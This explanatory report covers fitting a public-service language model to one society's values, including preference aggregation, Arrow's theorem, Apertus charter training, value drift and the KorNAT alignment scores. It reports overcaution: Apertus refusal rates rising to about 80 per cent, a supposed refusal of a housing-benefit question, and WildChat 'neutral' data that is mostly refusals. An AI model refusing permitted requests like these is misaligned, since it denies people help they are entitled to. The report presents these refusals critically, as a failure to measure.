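### Simulated firefighters and real passengers

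In the second simulation, a car has to reach its destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy roads (comfort). In both simulations, the researchers compared their method with PbMORL, an earlier algorithm that also learns a reward for each value but does not sort members into groups. They formed groups for PbMORL afterwards by choosing evenly spaced weights and assigning each member to the best match. They ran each method ten times.

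| | Firefighting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated members | 15 | 28 |
| Different value systems among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found by the new method | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Representativeness, new method | 0.968 | 0.908 |
| Representativeness, PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.890 |

The advantage is several times the variation between runs in firefighting, but barely larger than that variation in driving. Four to six groups could represent 14 value systems because people who weight values somewhat differently often make the same choices.

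Knowing the weights did not guarantee the best behaviour. In the firefighting task, an average of only 47 per cent of the groups' policies achieved one of the best possible trade-offs between the two values, although the others came close.

These societies were simulations designed to match the model. Every member had fixed weights and the same idea of what each value meant. The results show that the method can recover this structure when it exists, but they don't show that a real society has it. No member's values changed and the tests covered a single period of learning, so the results also provide no evidence about drift or value change.

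The earlier train study used a Swiss survey in which 388 passengers each made nine choices between two routes that differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and interval between trains. The researchers assumed that the passengers cared about time, cost and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices, and separate sets for three groups reproduced 84.5 per cent. About 262 passengers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost.

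The algorithm had no information about the purpose of each trip, yet business travellers were much more common in the time group and shoppers in the cost group. This makes the groups more believable, but they may reflect the purpose of the trip rather than the traveller's lasting values. Someone who pays for speed on a business trip may look for the cheapest ticket on Saturday. A public-service assistant that inferred a lasting value system from the business trip could misjudge what that person wants on other trips.

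Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also trained a network to predict the choices directly rather than through the three values, and it reproduced about 96 per cent of them. Because the network is flexible, some of its lead may come from memorising quirks of the 3,492 choices, but the researchers conclude that a simple weighting of easily understood values does not fully capture what passengers want. Making a target readable to officials may therefore make it fit people less well.

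Part of the problem is the weighted sum itself. Suppose two extreme options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) on two values, and a balanced option scores (0.45, 0.45). If the weights add up to 1, the balanced option always gets 0.45 and one of the extremes always gets at least 0.5, so no weights will select the balanced option. The model can only treat someone who prefers balance as making mistakes. A weighted sum also lets enough of one value make up for any loss of another, so if privacy has a weight of 0.1, searching everyone's bank records becomes acceptable once it saves enough money. A floor of human rights therefore has to exclude options before the scoring starts, rather than being added as another weight.

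### Do people agree on what a value means?

The model allows people to disagree about how important equal treatment is, but assumes that they nearly agree on what equal treatment is. Its designers support this assumption with sociological work on how members of a society pass on their values, and name medicine as a field where people nearly agree in this way. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

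Neither study tested the assumption. The simulated members shared one meaning by design. In the train study, the researchers defined a faster route as more time-efficient, and a route with fewer changes and shorter intervals as more comfortable. Coherence reached a perfect 1.0, but this shows only that the networks had learned these definitions.

Suppose 60 per cent of residents in the benefits office example think "treat like cases alike" means giving everyone the same deadline. The other 40 per cent think it means giving a hospital patient more time than someone who forgot, because their cases are different. Both groups care about this value more than any other. The shared grounding follows the majority, so refusing the patient's late claim counts as equal treatment. When the minority prefer to accept her claim, the program can account for their choice only by giving them a low weight for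 equal treatment and a high one for something else, such as helping people who cannot cope. It would then describe them as caring little about equality, when they actually disagree with the majority about what equality requires.

The method collects evidence that could expose this mistake, because members answer a separate question about each value. But a high coherence score would not rule the mistake out. If the two camps disagree about one pair in ten, coherence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, about as high as in the firefighting simulation, and those pairs may cover everything the parties argue about at elections. A low score can come from either disagreement or errors in learning. In the driving task, coherence for comfort was only 0.748 even though all the drivers had the same idea of comfort, so the error came from the learning.

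The assumption is harmless for train times but seems doubtful for the values on parliament's page, so the ministry should check coherence separately for each group and for the most disputed cases. If a value turns out to have two meanings, the ministry could list them as two values and let people weigh both. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest learning a separate grounding for each member in future work. That would describe disagreement more faithfully, but it would remove the common scale the model uses to compare people's weights.

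### One rule for people who disagree

Suppose the meanings are settled and the office needs a rule for late claims. Option A sets a strict deadline for everyone, B lets caseworkers extend the deadline for anyone who asks, and C allows a fixed list of exceptions, such as a stay in hospital. A scores 1 on equal treatment and 0 on help for people who cannot cope, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.6 on both. Of a hundred residents, 60 give equal treatment a weight of 0.8 and help a weight of 0.2, and the other 40 do the reverse.

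| | A: strict | B: lenient | C: exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for each of the 60 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Score for each of the 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| First choices | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Borda points | 120 | 80 | 100 |
| Average score | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Score of the worst-off group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A wins a majority vote and beats each rival by 60 to 40 in a direct contest. A also wins under the Borda count, in which each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. C wins if the weighted scores are averaged, or if the rule is to pick the option with the best result for the worst-off group.

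Votes and Borda points use only the order in which people rank the options. The average also depends on how much people gain or lose. If the choice changes from A to C, each of the 60 residents loses 0.2, or 12 in total, and each of the 40 residents gains 0.4, or 16 in total.

Supporters of A can say that 60 people asked for it and nobody put C first, but supporters of C can reply that everybody finds C tolerable, while A leaves 40 people with almost nothing they wanted. Averaging selects A once more than two thirds of the residents want it. The worst-off rule selects C even if 99 residents want A and one does not. Under that rule, how the program groups residents becomes a political decision, because a minority with its own group can determine the result, while one merged into a larger group has no influence.

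Both rules that choose C also need scores that mean the same thing for different people, and comparisons alone may not supply them. Suppose C really scored (0.5, 0.5). Each value would still rank the three options as before, and each resident would still prefer them in the same order. But the average would now be 0.56 for A and 0.50 for C, so the strict deadline would win. If residents answer consistently, no number of questions about which option is better can distinguish the two cases. (The worst-off rule chooses C in both.)

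### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn any set of individual rankings of at least three options into one consistent ranking for the group. Around 1950, he proved that every such procedure has a serious fault, because none can satisfy all three of these conditions: if everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y; the group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two options; and no single person always gets their way.

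Majority voting fails because it can produce a circular ranking. If one third of residents rank the options A–B–C, another third B–C–A, and the remaining third C–A–B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

The Borda count always produces a ranking, but that ranking can depend on irrelevant options. Suppose the example also includes option D, which has the same exceptions as C but a clumsier form, so that everyone finds it slightly worse than C. The 60 now rank the options A–C–D–B and the 40 rank them B–C–D–A. With three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for last, C overtakes A by 200 points to 180, although nobody has changed their mind about either option.

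Arrow's theorem does not rule out a machine that follows a society with divided opinions. It applies to procedures that must handle every possible set of rankings, and some sets cause no trouble. In the example, all residents see the options on one scale from strict to lenient. If everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite on that scale, majority voting cannot go in circles. The theorem also covers only procedures that ignore strength of preference. The average and the worst-off rule avoid this limit by using scores, but they require comparing one person's scores with another's. The designer still has to choose which condition to give up.

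### The voting rule inside preference learning

Training a model on residents' comparisons amounts to an unplanned vote, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls a "hidden ballot". In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that if a developer pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them, and fits one score per answer with the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores rank the answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count.

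*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate against its rivals equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted rate rises with the score, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score, and the average win rate is the Borda count on another scale. In the late-claims example, A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, C wins 50 per cent (40 against A and 60 against B) and B wins 40 per cent. The fitted scores are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Training on these scores would push the assistant towards the strict deadline.

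The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed method of drawing options for comparison, and a model that can score each answer independently. Real training uses few comparisons and one network for all questions, so it only approximates the rule. Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's answer before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many direct contests they win and also chooses A.

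Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant for American college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training the assistant on users' comparisons of its answers removes the information, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the students who need the money. Keeping the information would give a higher average benefit, but the comparisons don't record how much anyone stands to lose. The researchers also show that comparisons from a mixed group do not, in general, contain enough information to recover the average benefit, although they do in special cases, such as when people's differences from the average follow the same pattern for every option.

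Strength of feeling may not always deserve to count. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A rule that gave more weight to stronger feelings would favor fanatics.

The Borda count's sensitivity to near-copies matters more in language models than in elections. A model can word one answer in dozens of ways, and how often each answer appears among the candidates can change the scores. In a self-learning system, the model's current habits help determine which candidates people compare, so those habits can affect the scores of the answers that reflect them.

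People also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 40 lenient residents falsely rank C first, C beats A by 140 points to 120, and the lenient residents' score rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The other 60 can respond by falsely ranking C last, and A wins again. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that make such tactics pointless, including random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preference. Here it would have a 60 per cent chance of selecting A and a 40 per cent chance of selecting B. Everyone would then do best by reporting honestly, but the expected score would be 0.56 for the majority and 0.44 for the minority. Both groups would do better with C, which random dictatorship never selects.

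### Keeping several value systems side by side

Some decisions don't need the same answer for everyone. The assistant can write a short, formal letter to one resident and a longer, warmer one to another. The model of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suits such decisions because its policy can act on any group's weights. If it were applied to the claims themselves, however, it would give two neighbours with identical facts different deadlines because of their opinions, which would violate the first line of parliament's page. It would also require the government to keep a record of each resident's values, which is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep their affairs private.

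For common rules, several methods make disagreement explicit before resolving it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions, among others:

- MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward for each group and then trains one model for the group that would fare worst.
- Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the single score and looks for behaviour that no alternative beats in a majority of comparisons.
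- Maximal lotteries, which choose at random, with probabilities such that no other option or mixture would win a majority against the result on average.

In the late-claims example, MaxMin-RLHF would choose C, while the other two would choose A. In the three-way split above, where majority preferences form a cycle, a maximal lottery would give each option a probability of one third. According to the survey, some of this work has appeared only as preprints.

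Another possibility is for the score itself to show disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that learns a range of possible scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating that people disagree about it. They tested it on raters' comparisons made under two instructions, one to choose the more helpful answer and the other to choose the less harmful one, without telling the program which instruction applied to each comparison. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary scoring model preferred the harmful answer 25.1 per cent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range did so 13.4 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. The conflict was between two instructions rather than two parts of a society, so this is only indirect evidence that the method would work for the benefits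 office.

Even so, the office could use the idea without automating the decision. When residents' scores for a proposed rule on late claims differ widely, the assistant could refer the matter to officials and show them anonymous statistics on each group's weights, along with the option each aggregation rule would select. Parliament could then specify by law which aggregation rule applies to each kind of decision. For example, it could choose majority rule for opening hours and protection of the worst-off group for deadlines that can lead to someone losing their home.

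## How can a model be given one society's values?

Once parliament has settled what the society's values mean and which aggregation rule applies where, the ministry must then build them into a language model whose behaviour comes from text and ratings from all over the world. It can change the prompt alone, or train the model on a charter, local examples or records of what residents do. Training affects every answer, whatever the prompt contains, but officials cannot read the model's weights as they can a prompt.

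### Instructions and examples in the prompt

The easiest method is for the ministry to write instructions into the system prompt, a text that the model reads before every conversation. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the ministry can revise the instructions the same afternoon. If the prompt only tells the model to answer like a typical resident of the country, the model relies on what it learned about that country in training. The next section, on measurement, covers how well this works on four leading models. Adding examples to the prompt gives the model more information to use.

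Choenni and Shutova (2025), in *Self-Alignment*, tested whether five survey answers are enough. They used 237 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Each question was a sentence with a gap, such as "Religion is _ to me", and two possible answers, such as "important" and "unimportant". The procedure had three steps:

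1. Ask the model each question ten times and count how often it gives the answer that most people in the target country gave.
2. For every question on which it scores less than ten out of ten, choose five other survey questions and fill in the country's majority answers.
3. Put these five examples above the original question and ask again.

Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored below ten out of ten on 117 of the 237 questions when the United States was the target country. The examples improved its scores on about 85 of these (73 per cent), usually removing most of the error. They worked best when they shared words with the question, and their order made no difference. Command R, one of the four other models, improved on 65 per cent of its questions and stayed the same on 27 per cent.

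Five answers about friends and family seem to make the model draw on an outlook it already associates with such answers, since they cannot teach it what Americans think about religion. The method therefore needs a model that has learned enough about the country. Choenni and Shutova found that the models were better aligned with American values in English than with other countries' values in those countries' languages, and alignment was especially poor in Romanian. The examples also helped in other languages, but to varying degrees.

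The 73 per cent covers only questions that the model had missed at least once, so it doesn't count correct answers that the examples may have turned into wrong ones. All five models also date from 2024 or earlier. More basically, the score rewards only the majority answer. If 55 per cent of a country's people call religion important, a model that always gives that answer gets full marks, although 45 per cent disagree. An assistant steered this way would treat the 60 to 40 dispute over late claims as settled.

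In a self-learning assistant, the prompt also contains notes from the assistant's memory. The ministry may tell the assistant in its text to give people in hospital more time, while a note from last month records that strict deadlines led to fewer complaints. Somebody has to decide which takes priority.

### A written charter

A charter can also guide training. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write principles and a model uses them to criticise and compare answers. Developers then use these answers for training. People still choose the principles, but they no longer have to judge every answer.

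Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, gave part of that choice to the public in 2023. In Collective Constitutional AI, about a thousand Americans went online to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's. The organisers kept statements supported across groups with different opinions, trained a model on them and compared it with one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test and was about as good at language and mathematics. However, selecting for broad agreement removes the questions that divide people, which are the ones a benefits office most needs guidance on.

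#### The Swiss AI Charter

Switzerland has the best-documented attempt at a national charter. Apertus is an open language model from the country's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles based on constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building, federalism and multilingualism. The topics include clear and accurate answers, courtesy, preventing harm, collective decision-making, privacy and human control.

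The team asked 163 Swiss residents how far chatbots should follow each article, and used the answers of the roughly 88 per cent who passed an attention check. With neutral answers excluded, average agreement was 97.3 per cent. The lowest figure, 92.6 per cent, was for the article against giving advice reserved for licensed professionals. The team concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

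The survey supports only the weaker conclusion that hardly anyone in the sample objected. It had no comparison group abroad, and people in Canada or Japan might also want chatbots to be accurate and polite. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as the most important articles, and ranked collective decision-making, perhaps the most recognisably Swiss of the eleven, among the least important. As with China's list of core values, people can agree on the words and still disagree about what each one requires in a particular case.

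In the first version of Apertus, another language model decided what the charter required. Training on sensitive topics went as follows:

1. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted the training questions into controversial ones, whose answers depend on a person's ideology, and the rest. With additions from other collections, this gave 72,698 controversial questions and 380,537 others. The sorting matched volunteers' labels 73 per cent of the time, though the volunteers themselves were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the items.
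2. Five models, including Qwen3-32B itself, wrote answers to the controversial questions, some in the role of an invented person and some in a role based on the charter. Apertus wrote ten answers of its own to each question.
3. Qwen read the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9. It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The training program converted each rating into a percentile, the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. An answer that equalled or beat nine of the ten received 0.9.
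5. Training made answers with high percentiles more likely and those with low percentiles less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

For the uncontroversial questions, a general-purpose scoring model took Qwen's place.

Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but Qwen applied them to tens of thousands of cases. Its judgements may well match those of Swiss readers, but the team's main test of the ratings does not show whether they do, because it only checked whether the ratings fell as Qwen made answers worse step by step. A ministry could have a panel of residents rate a few hundred answers and see where Qwen's ratings differ from theirs. This would cost little compared with the training.

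#### What version 1.5 changed

In October 2026, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, described a new procedure. The model first goes through general preference optimisation, in which a judge picks out its best and worst answers without reference to the charter. A short charter step follows:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A newer Qwen model reads the answer and the charter, and writes advice on how to follow the charter more closely.
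3. The training program adds this advice to the question and calculates how probable the model now finds each piece of its original answer. Wording that conflicts with the advice becomes less probable.
4. Training moves the model towards these new probabilities when it sees the question alone.

The model learns to answer as if somebody had just reminded it of the charter. This step uses 8,354 questions, far fewer than before, all from an English safety collection. Xu and colleagues also tried letting the model criticise itself. That raised the charter score more, to 73.2 instead of 67.4, but lowered mathematics performance by about 3 per cent, so they kept Qwen.

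Only the smaller released model, with 8 billion weights, went through the charter step. The team skipped the step for the larger model, with 70 billion weights, because it appeared to damage its mathematical ability. After the release, the team traced the damage to a mismatch in how two training runs had split text into tokens. After the team corrected this, the charter step raised the larger model's score by 2.4 per cent.

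The table shows two measures after each stage. The charter score is a win rate in comparisons of answers, corrected for length. The refusal rate comes from a set of questions that sound harmful but are mostly harmless.

| After this stage | Charter score, 8B | Refusals, 8B | Charter score, 70B | Refusals, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 33.4 | 3.6% | 41.7 | 2.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 34.3 | 7.6% | 50.9 | 24.7% |
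| General preference optimisation | 56.8 | 79.0% | 72.2 | 67.6% |
| Charter step | 66.7 | 81.5% | omitted | omitted |

Most of the rise in the smaller model's charter score came before the charter step, and the larger model scored higher without that step than the smaller one did with it. This is probably because much of the charter describes qualities that any good assistant would have. Training for helpfulness makes answers clearer and fuller, and a judge using the charter scores such answers higher. A score of 72 is therefore weak evidence that a model has Swiss values. Separate scores for neutrality and collective decision-making would be more informative.

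Refusals rose steeply at the same time. Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful, because some of the questions deserve a refusal. A model this cautious might refuse to tell a woman who has left a violent husband how to claim housing benefit. The charter's first article calls for useful answers, yet the overall charter score rose while such failures probably became more common.

A charter also gives no guidance on subjects it leaves out. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026), an outside audit of Apertus, notes that the charter covers personal data but not copyright or attribution. The auditors also found that the models behaved differently depending on the language of the request. The smaller model produced stereotypes in 35 per cent of tests in German and 19 per cent in English. The larger model did worst in English, at 25 per cent, compared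 with 7 to 9 per cent in the other languages. In a multilingual country, a model with a single charter can therefore treat language groups differently.

The team also changed the system prompt. The prompt it recommended for the first version included a summary of the charter, but the default prompt of version 1.5 only introduces the model. Unless an operator adds the charter back, the model's values depend only on its weights, which a self-learning system may overwrite.

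### Fine-tuning on local data

The ministry could also train the model on its own material, such as laws, court decisions and good letters from caseworkers. Local data can teach a model a country's language, facts about the country, or the country's values. People can easily mistake progress on one of these for progress on the others.

More than a fifth of the 4.18 million fine-tuning examples for the first Apertus were regional. According to *Apertus*, the regional examples included 883,513 questions and answers under the heading WikiQA, 46,170 examples in Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language, and 6,179 in Swiss German dialects. Only 226 of all the fine-tuning examples, about one in 18,500, concerned the charter.

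Further training on Romansh for version 1.5 raised the smaller model's average score for translating German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, from 51.8 to 77.1 out of 100, as judged by bilingual raters. Two competing models scored 3.5 and 0. The smaller model's score on a test of local facts about Switzerland fell slightly, from 65.7 per cent after supervised fine-tuning to 64.6 per cent at the end of training, while its charter score doubled. A model may therefore write good Romansh but know little about the village it is writing to, and it may not treat late claims as the villagers would.

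#### Which stage sets a model's stances

Training examples can carry values even when nobody chose them for that purpose. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this happens during training. They started with four base models, which had learned to continue text but not to answer questions: two versions of Llama 3, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two of Qwen 3, with 4 and 8 billion.

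To measure the models' values, the researchers took 550 questions from a collection written by people in 75 countries, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion, climate action, the death penalty, religion and work. At regular points in training, each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its estimates on 92 per cent of them.

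Averaging these probabilities over all answers on topic T gives the model's value on that topic, v(T), which consists of three numbers that add up to 1. Bhatia and colleagues track its movement with two measures:

- Drift magnitude = v′(T)ₛ − v(T)ₛ, the change in the probability of stance s between the start and the end of a training stage.
- Drift time = (steps until the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point) / (all steps in the stage).

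If support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 over 1,000 steps and comes close to its peak by step 200, the drift magnitude is 0.15 and the drift time is 0.2.

"Drift" here means any change in a model's stances. The models had no target values to move away from, no society's values changed during the experiment, and people chose all the training data. So the results are about how a model acquires stances, rather than whether a self-learning system keeps them.

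Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect. The researchers trained each base model on one of two popular collections. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09, or roughly 500 of 6,000 steps. The researchers saved the model only every 500 steps, so the change may have come earlier. Alpaca hardly affected neutrality but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

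The difference comes from the collections themselves. Of the examples related to the 11 topics, 72.3 per cent of WildChat's were neutral, while 67 per cent of Alpaca's were supportive. But 62 per cent of a sample of WildChat's neutral examples were refusals rather than balanced answers. The refusals apparently came from the older OpenAI model that had written the answers. A government that trained its assistant on WildChat to make it impartial might instead get one that avoids answering questions on these topics.

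#### Preferences that differ only in style

The next step was preference optimisation, using three methods and two popular collections of paired answers. PPO trains a separate scoring model and penalises movement away from the starting model. DPO learns directly from the pairs and compares the model's probabilities with those of the starting model. SimPO also learns from the pairs but makes no comparison with a starting model, and it stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one is ahead by a set margin.

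After preference optimisation, most stances stayed closer to where fine-tuning had put them than the method's name would suggest. Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes at this stage as minimal, which fits many of their figures, such as a 5-point rise in support for abortion with PPO. But support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, and a government would want to know about a shift of that size.

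The researchers suspected that the paired answers were too alike. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers differed in tone, length or style but took much the same stance. To test this, they had another model write two answers to each of 9,453 questions, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They trained some models with the supporting answer marked as better and others with the labels reversed. The table shows the change in the favoured stance, in percentage points, for the smaller Llama after WildChat.

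| Topic and favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Climate action, support | +5 | +44 | +24 |
| Climate action, oppose | +4 | +57 | +2 |
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |

When the answers clearly differed in values, DPO changed the model's stances a lot. PPO barely changed them, probably because of its penalty, and they changed more when the penalty was weaker. SimPO moved the model towards support but hardly at all towards opposition. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens stances a model already has and shifts it only partway towards unfamiliar ones. Their results fit this account on immigration but not on abortion, where DPO moved the model at least as far towards opposition as towards support.

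#### What this means for a national model

A ministry that wants to influence its assistant's values should start with the fine-tuning examples, including those that seem unrelated to values. It could pick out the examples that touch on disputed subjects and count the stances expressed in them, as Bhatia and colleagues did with WildChat and Alpaca. If the examples in a popular collection mostly express stances the ministry doesn't want, it can remove those examples or add its own caseworkers' letters.

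It should then make sure that its preference pairs differ in the value at stake. Suppose caseworkers compare a graceful letter refusing a hospital patient's late claim with a clumsy letter that also refuses it. They will choose the graceful one, and the model will learn to write gracefully. To teach it how to treat the patient, they need to compare two equally well-written letters, one accepting the claim and one refusing it.

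A training method like DPO suits a ministry that wants to change a stance the model has inherited, while PPO with a strong penalty suits one that wants to keep the stances the model learned in fine-tuning and improve other things. Whichever it chooses, the ministry should test the model's stances often during the first tenth of fine-tuning, because a test at the end would not show which examples had caused a shift.

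These recommendations are based on small models and on subjects that people argue about worldwide, so stances on housing benefit might behave differently. There is some evidence that the pattern extends further. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which reports that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

Apertus's charter score rose mainly during preference optimisation, which seems to contradict the pattern, but the two projects measured different things. An answer about immigration can win more comparisons under the charter by becoming clearer, better supported and more courteous, while its stance stays the same. The Apertus team chose pairs of answers that differed widely in quality, but such answers do not necessarily differ in values.

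### Learning from what people do or tell

All the methods so far require somebody to write principles, examples or comparisons. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead observes what people do and infers which rewards would make their behaviour sensible. If a player in a game repeatedly gives up points to help a stranger, the program infers that the player values helping.

Oliveira and colleagues applied this to two groups of American adults, one white and one Latino, in *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025). The participants played a cooking game in which they could give ingredients to a disadvantaged player, but doing so lowered their own score. The Latino group helped more on average. The researchers then trained one artificial player on each group's games, and the player trained on the Latino group's games was also more generous. The difference also appeared in a new situation, in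 which the artificial players could give money to someone in need.

The result shows that a program can learn a difference between groups without anyone describing it, and can apply it to a decision it never observed. But the cooking game covers only one value, and its designers knew what to look for. The researchers also sorted the participants by ethnicity before the program learned anything, whereas the method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues forms groups from people's choices. A ministry that sorted residents by ethnicity would give some of them a more generous assistant because of their ethnic group. Parliament's first rule, to treat like cases alike, forbids this.

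Behaviour also doesn't show people's reasons, as with the resident who abandons a claim at the third form. Caseworkers who reject many late claims may have too little time to look for exceptions. An assistant that learned from their decisions would reproduce the effects of understaffing as if they were the society's values.

Stories can supply some of the missing reasons. Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, proposed that machines learn norms from stories, as children partly do. In their example, an agent has to fetch medicine from a pharmacy. An agent rewarded only for having the medicine would find it quickest to steal it. They therefore had many people write simple accounts of a visit to a pharmacy, and a program combined these into a map of the usual events and their order, such as waiting in the queue and paying. Rewarding the agent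 for following that sequence taught it to wait and pay.

Large language models have since been trained on far more stories than any research team could commission, so the method is now interesting mainly because it lets people choose the storytellers. The ministry could ask experienced staff to describe cases that they thought had gone well. Their accounts would include unwritten norms, like the telephone call before an investigation, but would give only the staff's side. A caseworker might remember a claim as a success because the office paid within the deadline, while the claimant remembers having to explain her illness to three different people. An assistant that learned only from staff accounts would not learn to avoid putting other claimants through this.

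## How is agreement with one society measured?

The ministry will want to know whether the training has worked before the assistant answers any letters. The usual method is to give the model questions that a sample of residents has already answered, then compare the two sets of answers. Researchers mostly use standardised surveys because, according to *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), no other source covers so many countries with the same questions and also records who gave each answer.

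Such a test measures one version of the system at one moment. It cannot detect drift or value change on its own, because detecting either requires measurements at different times.

### KorNAT's three value scores

*KorNAT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "national alignment" and the first test of how well a model fits South Korea. It divides national alignment into social values, meaning citizens' general opinions on important issues, and common knowledge, meaning what Koreans learn at school. The test has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions on values and 6,000 on knowledge.

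The researchers wanted value questions that Koreans were arguing about. They collected 125 keywords about social conflicts, such as those over gender, age and wealth, and 1,519 more from news published in the year up to July 2023. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, drafted questions from the keywords and related articles, and human editors revised the drafts twice.

6,174 Korean citizens over 19 chose among five answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers excluded people who failed trick questions or contradicted themselves when a question was reworded. They weighted the remaining answers by age, gender, education, region and income. People aged 60 and over make up about 20 per cent of the population but only 11.5 per cent of the respondents, so the age adjustment alone gives each of their answers a weight of about 1.7.

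Each question received 219 answers on average, which the researchers calculate keeps the error to about 5.5 percentage points. This is accurate enough for the nation as a whole, but a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would supply only four of those answers. The ministry would have to survey speakers of the minority language separately.

Lee and colleagues score a model's values in three ways:

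- Social value alignment (SVA) is the share of people who chose the same option as the model. If the model answers "agree" and 35 per cent of Koreans did too, it earns 0.35.
- Aggregated SVA (A-SVA) first merges "strongly agree" with "agree", and "strongly disagree" with "disagree".
- Neutral-processed SVA (N-SVA) makes "neutral" the only correct answer whenever neither side has more than half of the responses.

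No model can score 1, because Koreans disagree with one another. The highest possible scores are 0.450, 0.626 and 0.625, and a model that always answered "neutral" would get 0.190, 0.190 and 0.388.

The choice of score changed which of the seven models came first. Google's PaLM-2 led on SVA with 0.331 and on A-SVA with 0.532, but its N-SVA of 0.302 was below the baseline of always answering neutrally. HyperCLOVA X, which the Korean company Naver trained extensively on Korean text, came second to last on SVA and A-SVA. It came first on N-SVA with 0.414 and was the only model to beat that baseline. It apparently tends to stay neutral on questions that divide people, so whether that counts for or against it depends on whether a model should take the majority's side.

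To check whether the scores reflect Koreans' preferences, the researchers showed people answers with reasons from PaLM-2, the model with the highest A-SVA, and Llama-2, the model with the lowest. On 94 of 100 questions, most respondents preferred PaLM-2's answer. But the test compared only these two extremes, and PaLM-2 may also have given better explanations.

### Matching the majority or matching the disagreement

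Suppose the ministry asks residents whether the office should accept claims up to a month late. Fifty per cent agree, 30 per cent are neutral and 20 per cent disagree. Officials put the same question to the assistant many times, and it agrees 90 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent each for the other two answers. The most common answer is the same, so by that standard the match is perfect. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares, gives a different result:

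½ × (|50 − 90| + |30 − 5| + |20 − 5|) = 40 percentage points

In other words, the assistant would have to change 40 of every 100 answers to match what residents think. The table compares this assistant with two others.

| | Always agrees | Agrees 90% of the time | Answers in the residents' proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same most common answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SVA | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.38 |
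| N-SVA | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Total variation distance | 50 points | 40 points | 0 points |

SVA and the distance rank the three assistants in opposite orders. A model that reproduces public opinion perfectly gets the lowest SVA, because it often gives minority answers.

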